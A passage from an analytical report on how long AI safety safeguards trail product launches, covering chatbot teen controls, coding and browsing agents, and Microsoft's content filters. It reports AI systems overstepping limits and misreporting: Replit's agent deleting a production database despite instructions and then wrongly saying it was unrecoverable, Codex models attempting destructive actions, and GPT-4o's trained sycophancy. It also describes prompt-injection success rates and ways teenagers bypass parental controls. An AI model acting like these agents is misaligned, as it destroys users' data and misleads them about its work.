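Age prediction did worse. Testers set up several accounts with a stated age of 19, then behaved like young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts across more than 160 chats. They discussed puberty, middle school homework and locker combinations, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved an account to the teen version. The system may need more than a week of evidence, but OpenAI had said it would default to the safer experience when it was unsure, and a user saying she is 13 is good reason for doubt.

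Some controls failed because teenagers could get around them. During Study Hours, which parents can set, new chats start in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting "@study" from the message box. Quiet Hours shut the app down completely, but a teenager can get around them by changing the device's time zone.

Other protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for explicit romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch, and it generally didn't provide methods of self-harm. The psychiatrists judged much of its advice sound. It was better at refusing to cause harm directly than at involving other people, which is what the parental controls were supposed to add.

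Even alerts that worked perfectly would reach only families that had linked their accounts. Common Sense Media argues that parental controls on social media have done little for most families because many parents never turn them on or don't understand how they work. If, hypothetically, one family in ten linked accounts, alerts that caught 90% of crises in those families would reach parents in only 9% of all crises. This is a strong reason to prefer protections that are on by default, such as those in the teen version.

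### Character.AI, Grok and Sora 2

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. Global News reported that a Florida mother sued the company in 2024, alleging that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and the limit took effect the next month. This was much stricter than parental controls because it removed the capability from minors.

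Character.AI also had filters, and a court filing that Brinsa quotes describes how one failed. A researcher posed as a 12-year-old in a sexual exchange with a character who said he was 21. The filter blocked one of the character's messages but let the conversation continue, and he then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, telling her, "no one can see us."

The company later filed for bankruptcy, and a bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories. Lawsuits are a limited incentive partly because a bankrupt company may have little left to pay families with claims against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for replacing voluntary commitments with a legal duty of care.

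xAI released Grok's image generator in August 2025 with a "spicy mode" for sexual content. After X made it easy to edit posted photos in December, people used Grok to undress real women and children without their consent. In January 2026 xAI first limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, then announced a block on putting real people in revealing clothing. The paywall reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool, but TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’* reported that paying subscribers could still remove the clothing from photos of real people.

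"Nudification" apps, which make fake nude images from ordinary photos, had existed for years, so a company adding a sexual mode to an image tool could foresee before release that someone would try it on a photo of a real person. This makes it hard to explain the five-month lag as time spent learning about the risk.

Common Sense Media tested Grok with teenage accounts between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, in its app, on its website and on X. The testers found unacceptable risks in every mode, including Kids Mode, so parents could not rely on that child safety feature. They also found that companion characters engaged in erotic role-play with teenage users.

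Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, had more safeguards at launch. Its app came out with parental controls on 30 September 2025, one day after ChatGPT received its own. Parents could turn off direct messages and choose a feed that wasn't personalised. Adding these controls was easier because OpenAI could reuse the account-linking system it had just built. But three weeks after launch, Common Sense Media rated Sora an unacceptable risk and found its guardrails less robust than ChatGPT's.

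OpenAI also required living people to opt in before others could use their likeness in a video. The rule didn't cover historical figures, and users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request and let other estates opt out too. OpenAI also failed to enforce the opt-in rule for the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness appeared in videos although he hadn't opted in. It strengthened that protection within three weeks of launch.

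### The warnings before the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, then began rolling back the update three days after its release.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in an A/B test, where some users try the new version and others keep the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI later disclosed that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the checks used to decide whether to launch tested for it.

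FXStreet (2025) reported that OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the tests overrule the experts' impressions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also cites the missing test and the testers' doubts as signs that the release was premature.

The cause was a change OpenAI made to the model's training to improve the product. According to the company's account in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened an existing safeguard, the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check".

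The A/B test was also a poor way to catch this fault. People tend to like flattery, so a model trained to win their approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval. The ratings and the A/B test measured much the same thing, so they weren't the two independent reasons to launch that they appeared to be. The expert testers were the only people whose judgement didn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answers.

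The missing safeguard was a pre-launch test for a risk OpenAI had known about for some time. The three-day lag therefore understates the delay, although the company reacted quickly once the public complained.

### Features that companies held back

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that takes frequent snapshots of a computer's screen so that the user can later search for something they saw. Security researchers who examined early versions found that Recall stored this record without adequate protection, so malicious software could copy a history of the user's messages and financial details. In June, days before the planned launch, Microsoft promised to leave the feature off by default, encrypt the record, and require users to prove their identity before opening it. It then postponed the launch, sent the revised version to testers in November, and released it generally in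 April 2025.

Recall and its safeguards therefore reached the public together, about ten months late. But this isn't evidence that Microsoft would have waited without outside pressure. The company changed its plan after researchers publicly criticised it, much as OpenAI and xAI acted after complaints. Unlike in those cases, outsiders could examine Recall before ordinary customers had it, so the criticism came early enough to prevent harm. Announcing a product before releasing it can be useful simply because it gives outsiders that chance.

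OpenAI planned to let verified adults generate erotic content in ChatGPT in late 2025, then moved the launch to early 2026 while it refined age prediction, according to Push.fm's *OpenAI rolls out age-prediction system on ChatGPT to protect younger users*. Age prediction began rolling out in January 2026, and Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked it to the company's preparations for adult content. By September, after repeated delays, the adult mode still had no launch date, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported.

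Here the safeguard came first, and OpenAI has given up months of possible revenue. The delay looks sensible given how age prediction performed in the August and September tests. If OpenAI relied on that system alone, a 13-year-old with an account registered to a 19-year-old might get the erotic version. Requiring every adult to prove their age would be safer, but OpenAI would have to collect identity data from many people who only want to use a chatbot.

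OpenAI also had a commercial reason to build age prediction, which protects children, because adult mode required it. Managers have more reason to finish a safeguard quickly when a launch depends on it. Quiet hours don't make a new product possible, which may be one reason they took nearly three years.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has required safeguards of this kind before release. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban on AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect about eleven months after the Grok scandal.

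The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it. For images of adults, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes a requirement for the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". General image tools can stay on the market if their providers include adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Europe therefore treats safeguards as a condition of release for this harm.

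The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €700 million, which could easily exceed what a large company would earn by launching an image tool a few months early.

The EU's ban on AI nudification may matter less to a small website whose owners are hard to find. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge the law, but regulators will probably find it easier to make a company like xAI add a filter than to close sites that exist only to produce nudified images.

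## Do safeguards arrive later in coding and browsing agents?

A few weeks without the right safeguard matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. When a chatbot's safeguard fails, the result is usually text, which a person may or may not act on, but an agent acts on its own. Coding agents run commands on a programmer's computer. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* notes that browsing agents can send emails, open cloud files and complete purchases. A successful prompt injection can therefore leak a company's code or spend a user's money before anyone notices.

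Agents can also help test the competition argument, which predicts the longest delays for safeguards that protect outsiders. A bad command mostly hurts the customer running the agent, and many of those customers are programmers who can judge the risk. If the argument is right, agents should get basic protections sooner than ChatGPT got parental controls.

### Codex

OpenAI's current documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, describes Codex as a coding agent that starts with network access off and can typically change files only in the current project's folder. Whether these restrictions applied from the first release depends on which Codex product and operating system a programmer used.

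OpenAI released Codex CLI, which runs on the programmer's own computer, on 16 April 2025 and labelled it "experimental". By default, it asked for approval before every file change and almost every command. A Full Auto mode dropped the approvals, and an early README (the program's introductory file) promised that every command in this mode would run without network access and inside the working folder. This was true on Macs, where Codex used Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandbox. Further down, the same file said that on Linux "there is no sandboxing by default" and advised users to set up an isolated container themselves. A Linux user who read only the promise could have switched on Full Auto believing that the network was off. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, searched the code on release day and found no sign of a sandbox for any system except macOS.

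OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* (2025) shows that Codex had a Linux sandbox by 27 August. The release lag on Linux was so at most 133 days, and perhaps much less, since the sandbox may be older than that page. Windows users waited longer for a native sandbox. It was still experimental in November, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), although they could run the Linux version instead.

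The cloud version of Codex had the stricter defaults from its first day. OpenAI launched it as a research preview on 16 May 2025 (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). Each task ran in its own container on OpenAI's servers, and the agent had no internet access during the task. OpenAI (2025) also published a safety addendum that day.

Eighteen days later, OpenAI let users connect the agent to the internet. The setting was off by default, and Sam Altman warned of "complex tradeoffs" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). OpenAI's documentation listed dangers including prompt injection and the theft of code or passwords. OpenAI later said it had kept the agent offline while it gathered early feedback, and that users had said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves.

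The restriction came first and the riskier capability followed, which is the opposite of the order that critics complain about. This also partly fits the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI learned in 18 days that users wanted internet access, but that doesn't show they could use it safely.

OpenAI noticed in real use that Codex models were more likely to try destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during a task, a fault that a network setting can't fix. It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. That training arrived six months after the cloud agent.

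### Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the agent's original safeguard as the simplest possible. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. These approval prompts launched with the agent, so their lag is zero.

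The approval prompts in Anthropic's coding agent began to fail within weeks. Users tired of them, and Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of them. Anthropic responded with a sandbox, listed in its release notes for 20 October 2025, 238 days after the agent launched. Most commands inside the sandbox needed no approval, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

The sandbox was weaker protection than that figure suggests. According to Anthropic's documentation, users had to switch it on, it worked only on Linux and macOS, and by default the agent could still read most of the computer's files. Commands could also run outside the sandbox. Ten days after the launch, Anthropic added a setting that let a company's administrators prevent this.

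Anthropic could probably have released at least a Mac version of the sandbox much sooner. That version relies on Seatbelt, an existing macOS feature that OpenAI had used in Codex CLI six months earlier. Anthropic presents the sandbox as a lesson from real use, which is believable, but security engineers had known for decades that people click through repeated warnings.

The next safeguard was auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive or likely to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and announced general availability on 10 July. Claude Code became generally available on 22 May 2025. Auto mode came 393 days after Claude Code if we compare their previews and 414 days after if we compare their general availability dates, so the lag is similar at both stages.

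Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a research firm replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

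| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. If Anthropic had used both checks together, the testers would have caught only six commands that auto mode missed. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

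Testers working on somebody else's project, where mistakes don't affect them, may be more careless than programmers protecting their own files. Anthropic found a smaller difference in the same direction in real sessions. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the kind of work they were doing may explain some of the difference.

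Claude Code had a safeguard from the start, so its release lag was zero. But in its first months that safeguard was poor protection, because the permission prompt catches only about one dangerous command in seven, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. Auto mode is a large improvement over that mode. Like the sandbox, it is also a capability feature, and Anthropic advertises that business users who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes.

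Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, with a safeguard already in place instead of adding one later. Its users can't be expected to judge code, so the first version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folder the user had chosen. The virtual machine had to be able to contact Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this connection to copy files out. Anthropic then restricted the connection to requests that used the session's own credentials.

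### The Model Context Protocol

A sandbox matters less once the user connects the agent to outside services. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to tools and data such as calendars or code repositories, on 25 November 2024. Authorization, the part that governs which services an application may use on someone's behalf, entered the specification 121 days later, on 26 March 2025. The delay mattered less because most early connections ran on the user's own computer, and authorization becomes important when the tool is on someone else's server.

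Authorization also can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has. A connector to a code repository can pass every security check and still deliver a file containing a prompt injection. Administrators of Claude Code got a central list of allowed and forbidden MCP connections on 17 October 2025, nearly eleven months after MCP was released.

Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2 June 2026) introduced the Agent Control Specification, an open standard that it asked developers to think of as "the MCP or A2A of agent safety". (A2A is a standard for communication between agents.) A developer writes the rules for an agent in a file, and software enforces them at five checkpoints: when input arrives, when the agent calls the model, when its stored state changes, when it uses a tool, and when it produces output. The same file is supposed to work with any toolkit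 for building agents, including those unconnected to Foundry, Microsoft's own platform.

Microsoft's specification came 554 days after Anthropic's MCP. That is a long time for the industry to have a standard for connecting agents to tools but no comparable standard for restraining them, and Microsoft itself wrote that trust "has not kept pace" with deployment. Because the two standards came from different companies, the gap does not measure one company's release lag, and many products had their own controls in the meantime. Engineers also need to see which controls work before they agree on a common form, which is a reason for such standards to come late. KPMG and IBM were among the specification's early supporters, but it offers protection only once developers build it into their agents.

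### Browsing agents

Coding agents can do useful work without network access, but a browsing agent needs the web, so its developer has to let it read hostile pages and hope that it ignores the instructions in them. Companies took different approaches to releasing browsing agents with this weakness.

In August 2025, Anthropic released its browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, to only 1,000 paying subscribers and published its test results. Across 123 test cases, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% with them. The lower rate is still high for software that can read someone's email. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, a user who encountered ten would have about a 70% chance of falling victim to at least one. In November, when Anthropic opened the extension to more subscribers, it reported an attack success rate of about 1%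 for a newer model on a different test.

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, much more widely on 21 October 2025, with the agent as a preview for paying users (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). In the launch post, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would not remove every risk and told users to monitor the agent. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that for details of its defences OpenAI mostly referred readers to a July system card for an earlier agent. In another post, he wrote that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent at all times. Anthropic's later experiment with approval prompts suggests that companies should not rely much on users to do this.

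A day after the launch, Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, explained the safeguards more fully on X. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added systems to detect attacks. Users could run the agent logged out of their accounts, and a Watch Mode required them to monitor it on sensitive sites. But Stuckey still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", according to Fortune (2025).

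Two months later, on 22 December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a further defence, an AI attacker trained to find weaknesses in the browser agent. Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI’s ChatGPT security* reported that after the attacker found some, OpenAI released a model trained to resist such attacks and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. An automated attacker can be trained against an unreleased agent, so OpenAI could have done at least some of this work before October. OpenAI also conceded that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company has since discontinued Atlas.

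Perplexity launched its AI browser, Comet, in July 2025. In August, Brave, a competing browser maker, disclosed that Comet's assistant was vulnerable to prompt injection. Brave had a commercial interest in embarrassing a rival, but its later research, reported by Fortune (2025) in December, found the same type of weakness in AI browsers generally.

OpenAI's most drastic protection came later still. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that cuts off live web access, Agent Mode and several other features through which an attacker could extract private data. Business and institutional customers got it on 13 February 2026, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Personal accounts got it 111 days later, on 4 June. OpenAI said in February that most users didn't need the setting, which may explain the order, but a journalist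 or activist with a personal account could have needed it as much as any executive.

Lockdown Mode works by stopping requests from leaving OpenAI's network, so a hijacked chatbot can't send a password to anyone, even if no model recognises the attack. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI Help*, that the chatbot can still read a malicious instruction and give a wrong answer because of it. The setting protects people from the agent's weaknesses by switching Agent Mode off. In February OpenAI also began to put "Elevated Risk" labels on some features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, including Codex's internet access, which had already been available for eight months. The label standardised warnings that users had already been getting.

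Models have become much harder to hijack. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several coding agents with browser tools. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode.

Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI updated its checker shortly afterwards. The result is also less precise than it would be with 720 independent attempts. If the ten runs of a scenario usually end the same way, the test amounts to about 72 separate trials, and zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on the same generation of Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no permission checks, so most of the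 protection apparently came from the models' training.

Real attackers can also keep trying. On a different benchmark, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5% to 6% of the time.

### Replit's deleted database

The best-known accident with a coding agent involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from customers' descriptions. Although Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted his production database (the live one, not a test copy), which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

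Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company had started automatically separating development databases from production ones. The agent could then experiment on a copy without touching live data. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Replit had launched its agent in September 2024, so its separation of test data from live data came about ten months late. Professional programmers had kept the two apart for decades because people make mistakes while experimenting, and that reason applies at least as strongly to an AI agent. Some of Replit's customers had never programmed and wouldn't have known to set up the separation themselves. It is hard to see what the company needed to learn from real use before adding it. The speed of the response also suggests that the work was not especially difficult.

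### Design or incident

The table puts the main lags together. Each is measured from the first public release of the agent or protocol.

| Agent or protocol | Safeguard | Release lag | Main reason for its arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Container without internet access | None | Design |
| Codex CLI | Sandbox on macOS | None | Design |
| Codex CLI | Sandbox on Linux | At most 133 days | Extension of the original design |
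| Claude Code | Approval prompts | None | Design |
| Claude Code | Sandbox | 238 days | Users tired of prompts |
| Claude Code | Auto mode | 393 days | Users tired of prompts |
| MCP | Authorization | 121 days | Growth of remote connections |
| ChatGPT agent | Lockdown Mode | 7 months for businesses, nearly 11 for individuals | Continuing risk of prompt injection |
| Replit's agent | Separate databases | About 10 months | Deletion of a customer's data |

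Agents got basic protections sooner than consumer chatbots did, as the competition argument predicts for safeguards that benefit the buyer. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched coding agents with some limit on what the agent could do on its own, and both improved that limit without a lawsuit forcing them to. Replit is the clear case of a safeguard added after an accident. This comparison may make the industry look better than it is, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish dated release notes and many smaller agent vendors don't.

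Most of the safeguards that came at launch were established and easy to add: containers, existing operating system features, and prompts to the user. Auto mode took longer partly because it has to judge whether an action is dangerous, and Anthropic could study that better once it had records of what agents do and what people approve. That doesn't explain the delay in Claude Code's sandbox or Replit's database safeguards, since established methods for both were available from the start.

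Commercial incentives probably influenced the order too. The sandbox and auto mode made Claude Code safer, and also more pleasant to use because they reduced interruptions. Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT less useful, and individual users waited nearly 11 months for it.

No company has a complete defence against prompt injection, so nobody can yet calculate the full lag between the release of a browsing agent and the arrival of that safeguard. Developers can only decide how many people to expose to the risk while they reduce how often attacks succeed. In 2025, Anthropic began with 1,000 people, while OpenAI offered its agent to every paying user of a new browser.

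## Do safeguards carry weaker guarantees on developer platforms?

A bank that wants its own customer-service chatbot will usually rent a language model from a cloud platform and build an application around it. The platform's safety filters come with the model. The vendor's terms, which the bank's customers never see, determine what the vendor owes if either the model or the filters stop working.

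Microsoft's platform is the best place to compare safety features with capability features, because Microsoft labels the release stage of most features and documents what happens when a filter fails. The platform is now called Microsoft Foundry, and its earlier names include Azure AI Studio and Azure AI Foundry. Azure OpenAI is the part that offers OpenAI's models.

### Microsoft's filters since 2023

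Microsoft made Azure OpenAI generally available in January 2023. *Content filtering*, a documentation page from October 2024, describes the service's filters, which by default check prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filters don't apply to Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. Customers can adjust how strict they are, but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off.

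Microsoft also sells filters as a separate service, Azure AI Content Safety, which can check text written by people or any model. Most of the dates in this table come from Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*.

| Safeguard | Public preview | General availability | Time in preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 months |
| Detection of jailbreaks typed by users | November 2023 | August 2024 | 9 months |
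| Detection of prompt injections in documents | March 2024 | August 2024 | 5 months |
| Detection of copied text, such as song lyrics | November 2023 | August 2024 | 9 months |
| Groundedness detection | March 2024 | Still in preview in June 2026 | At least 27 months |
| Controls on agents' tool calls | November 2025 | Still in preview in June 2026 | At least 7 months |

Since March 2024 Microsoft has sold the jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors together as Prompt Shields. They became generally available 19 months after Azure OpenAI, so they came late for chatbots. But that was still nine months before Microsoft's agent service, and agents need the detectors more than chatbots do.

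Groundedness detection has been in preview the longest. It compares a model's reply with documents the customer supplied and flags statements the documents don't support. If a shop's refund policy allows 30 days and its chatbot tells a shopper 60, the detector should flag the answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, in April 2026 it was available in only four regions and only for streamed replies, which appear on screen as the model generates them.

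Microsoft markets groundedness detection much more confidently. In August 2026 it told customers on its product page that they could use the feature to "ensure outputs are reliable, accurate, and grounded in data", and a buyer who read only that page would not expect the feature to be unfinished.

The competition argument doesn't explain this delay well. A false answer about refunds costs the shop money, so both the shop and Microsoft have good reason to want the detector finished. It may just be hard to build. Microsoft kept working on the feature and in September 2024 added a preview of a tool that rewrites unsupported statements.

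### Agents in production, guardrails in preview

A filter for a chatbot can check what the user types and what the model replies. An agent also sends requests to tools, such as an email program or a database, and reads their responses. The requests may contain harmful content, and the tools' responses may contain a prompt injection.

Microsoft's agent service entered public preview in late 2024, according to *New capabilities in Azure AI Foundry to build advanced agentic applications* (Microsoft). It became generally available on 19 May 2025, the day *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Foundry Agent Service* was published (MadsBolaris, 2025). Controls on tool calls and tool responses entered public preview about six months later, on 18 November, according to *Foundry Control Plane* (slbird, 2025).

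On 16 March 2026 Microsoft's *Foundry Agent Service is GA* (2026) introduced a second generation of the service as an answer to the problems of getting agents into production. Microsoft made only some of it generally available. "Prompt agents", which customers define with instructions and settings, reached that stage, while "hosted agents", which run the customer's own code, stayed in preview. In June, Microsoft's overview of its guardrails still listed those for agents as a preview, more than a year after the first agents became generally available. (A guardrail, in Microsoft's terms, is a named set of controls.)

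Agents had more protection than these dates suggest. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the one on its underlying model, so its inputs and final replies still go through filters. Some safety tools also reached general availability quickly. The AI Red Teaming Agent, which attacks a customer's agent to find its weaknesses, was generally available on the day the tool-call controls entered preview.

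Many capabilities were in preview too. In a recap of its Build conference on 2 June, Microsoft (2026) listed seven agent features and seven features for trust, observability and security.

| Stage on 2 June 2026 | Agent features | Trust, observability and security features |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | 1 | 0 |
| General availability expected within weeks | 2 | 0 |
| Public preview | 4 | 3 |
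| Private preview or coming soon | 0 | 2 |
| Open source, with no stage given | 0 | 2 |

The agent features were somewhat closer to full release, but the difference is small, and new features announced at a conference tend to be previews whatever their purpose. Some of the trust features also have little to do with safety, such as one that estimates how much money an agent makes for the business.

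Several of the capabilities then became generally available. Routines, which run an agent on a schedule, went from preview in June to general availability in September, and browser automation followed in October. In November, Brady (2026) reported in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* that voice agents and a tool for connecting agents to one another were also generally available. Guardrails with customer-written rules were only in private preview. The post's opening summary doesn't list the existing agent guardrails among the features that became generally available, though a short summary may leave things out.

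One important safeguard for hosted agents did become generally available by the time of Brady's November post. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) had described it in September as a policy that limits the internet addresses an agent can contact. In audit mode the policy records the agent's connections, and in enforced mode it blocks any that the customer hasn't allowed. Like OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, it doesn't depend on a filter recognising the attack. Microsoft had expected hosted agents themselves to be generally available by early July, so the policy probably lagged them by three to five months.

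### What "preview" means in the contract

Microsoft begins its instructions for setting up agent guardrails by warning that the preview has no service-level agreement and that some functions may be missing or limited. It says "we don't recommend it for production workloads", though the instructions go on to explain how to protect an agent that the public will use.

Microsoft gives other parts of the same platform firmer terms. In June it advertised the platform's knowledge bases, which agents search, as "SLA-backed". A customer could therefore expect some compensation for a long knowledge base outage but not for a failed guardrail setup. Yet a failed guardrail might expose private data, while a failed search is usually an inconvenience.

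A preview label can also keep cautious companies from using a safeguard. Suppose the bank bans preview features in production. It could deploy the agent, which is generally available, but not the controls on the agent's tool calls, which are still in preview. A rule meant to protect customers from unreliable software would then remove a protection. To avoid this, the bank would have to break its own rule, buy a guardrail from another company, or wait until the controls are generally available.

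Microsoft could have attached stronger terms to a preview. In February 2026 it put FLUX.2 [pro], an image generator from Black Forest Labs, into public preview "with Microsoft-backed SLAs" (Microsoft, 2026). This is only one exception, but it was made for a capability rather than a safeguard.

Customers don't necessarily treat previews as tests. *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026* (Jeff, 2026) reports that thousands of customers had adopted Microsoft's voice agents by the time they became generally available in November 2026. A preview voice feature may drop calls, but a preview guardrail is riskier to rely on because it may stop working without anyone noticing.

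### When the filter is down

Microsoft's built-in filters fail open. Its April 2026 documentation describes three possible outcomes when an application sends a prompt:

1. If the filter flags the prompt, the application gets an error (code 400) and no reply.
2. If the filter flags the model's answer, the application gets a response whose "finish reason" is "content_filter", usually with no text.
3. If the filter is down or too slow, the model's answer goes through unfiltered.

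In the third case, the response has code 200, the standard web code for success. In Microsoft's example its finish reason is "length", which an ordinary answer can also have. The only sign of a problem is an error further inside the response, with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. If they don't, their users will see the unfiltered text, and neither the users nor the developers will know about the error.

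The October 2024 documentation described the same behaviour, so it has lasted at least 18 months. But the older example put the error in a field named "content_filter_result", while the newer one uses "content_filter_results", as ordinary replies in the older documentation already did. If the service always returned the plural, a developer's check that used the name from the older example could never have found an error.

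Suppose an application handles 10 million requests a day, or 300 million in a 30-day month. As in the earlier filter example, one request in a thousand is harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those when it is running.

| Share of the time the filter is up | Requests that go unfiltered in a month | Harmful requests the filter would have caught | Harmful requests it misses while running |
|---|---|---|---|
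| 99.9% | 300,000 | 285 | 14,985 |
| 99% | 3,000,000 | 2,850 | 14,850 |
| 95% | 15,000,000 | 14,250 | 14,250 |

At 99.9% uptime, outages let 300,000 requests through unfiltered, which adds only about 2% to the harmful requests that the filter misses while running. Outages and filter misses would cause equal numbers of failures if uptime fell to 95%, the filter's catch rate. Failing open matters most for the best filters. If a filter caught 99.9% of harmful requests and had 99.9% uptime, outages would cause half of the failures.

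Outages come in blocks, but the calculation assumes that harmful requests arrive evenly. An uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and an attacker who knew when it occurred could send thousands of requests during it. A malicious developer with direct access to the service would learn the timing from Microsoft's error message, but an ordinary user of the bank's chatbot would not see that message.

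Microsoft has understandable reasons for this design. If the filter failed closed, the application would stop whenever either the model or the filter did. With two independent parts that are each up 99.9% of the time, the application's expected downtime would double, from 43 minutes a month to 86. At that uptime, failing closed would refuse 300,000 requests a month in the example, 299,700 of them harmless. If the model's service agreement counted those refusals as failures, Microsoft might owe customers credits. Because an unfiltered answer returns a success code, an uptime measure based on error codes would not count the filter's outage.

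Customers also have different needs. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes would probably prefer an unfiltered summary to none, while a homework app for ten-year-olds should show an error message instead of unfiltered text. Microsoft's flag lets each developer choose, because an application that checks it can block unfiltered output. The model's refusal training still works during a filter outage, and Microsoft separately monitors the service for abuse.

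Still, the default works best for developers who have read the documentation carefully. Microsoft could instead return an error whenever the filter hadn't run and let customers such as the hospital opt out. Opting out would take the hospital's developers a few minutes, while the current default leaves a careless developer's users unprotected.

### When an agent's guardrail replaces its model's

Customers can also weaken protection by accident, even when every part of the system is working. A guardrail that a customer assigns to an agent "fully overrides" the guardrail on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model has violence detection set to High for inputs and outputs, but the agent has it set to Low, with no violence controls for tool calls or tool responses.

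| Where content passes | Model's guardrail | What happens in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | High | Scanned at Low |
| Request to a tool | Not applicable | Not scanned |
| Tool's response | Not applicable | Not scanned |
| Final reply | High | Scanned at Low |

The unscanned tool calls matter because an agent can do harm without putting anything harmful in its reply. If a user persuades the agent to email a threat to a former partner, the threat is in the request to the email tool. The final reply might be only "Your message has been sent", which a filter on the reply would not flag.

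It is harder to tell whether Low is weaker than High, because the same page contradicts itself. It calls Low the least restrictive setting but says it flags content "at low severity and above", and it calls High the most restrictive but says it flags only the most severe content. Under those descriptions, a moderately violent message would be stopped at Low and allowed at High, which would make Low the stricter setting.

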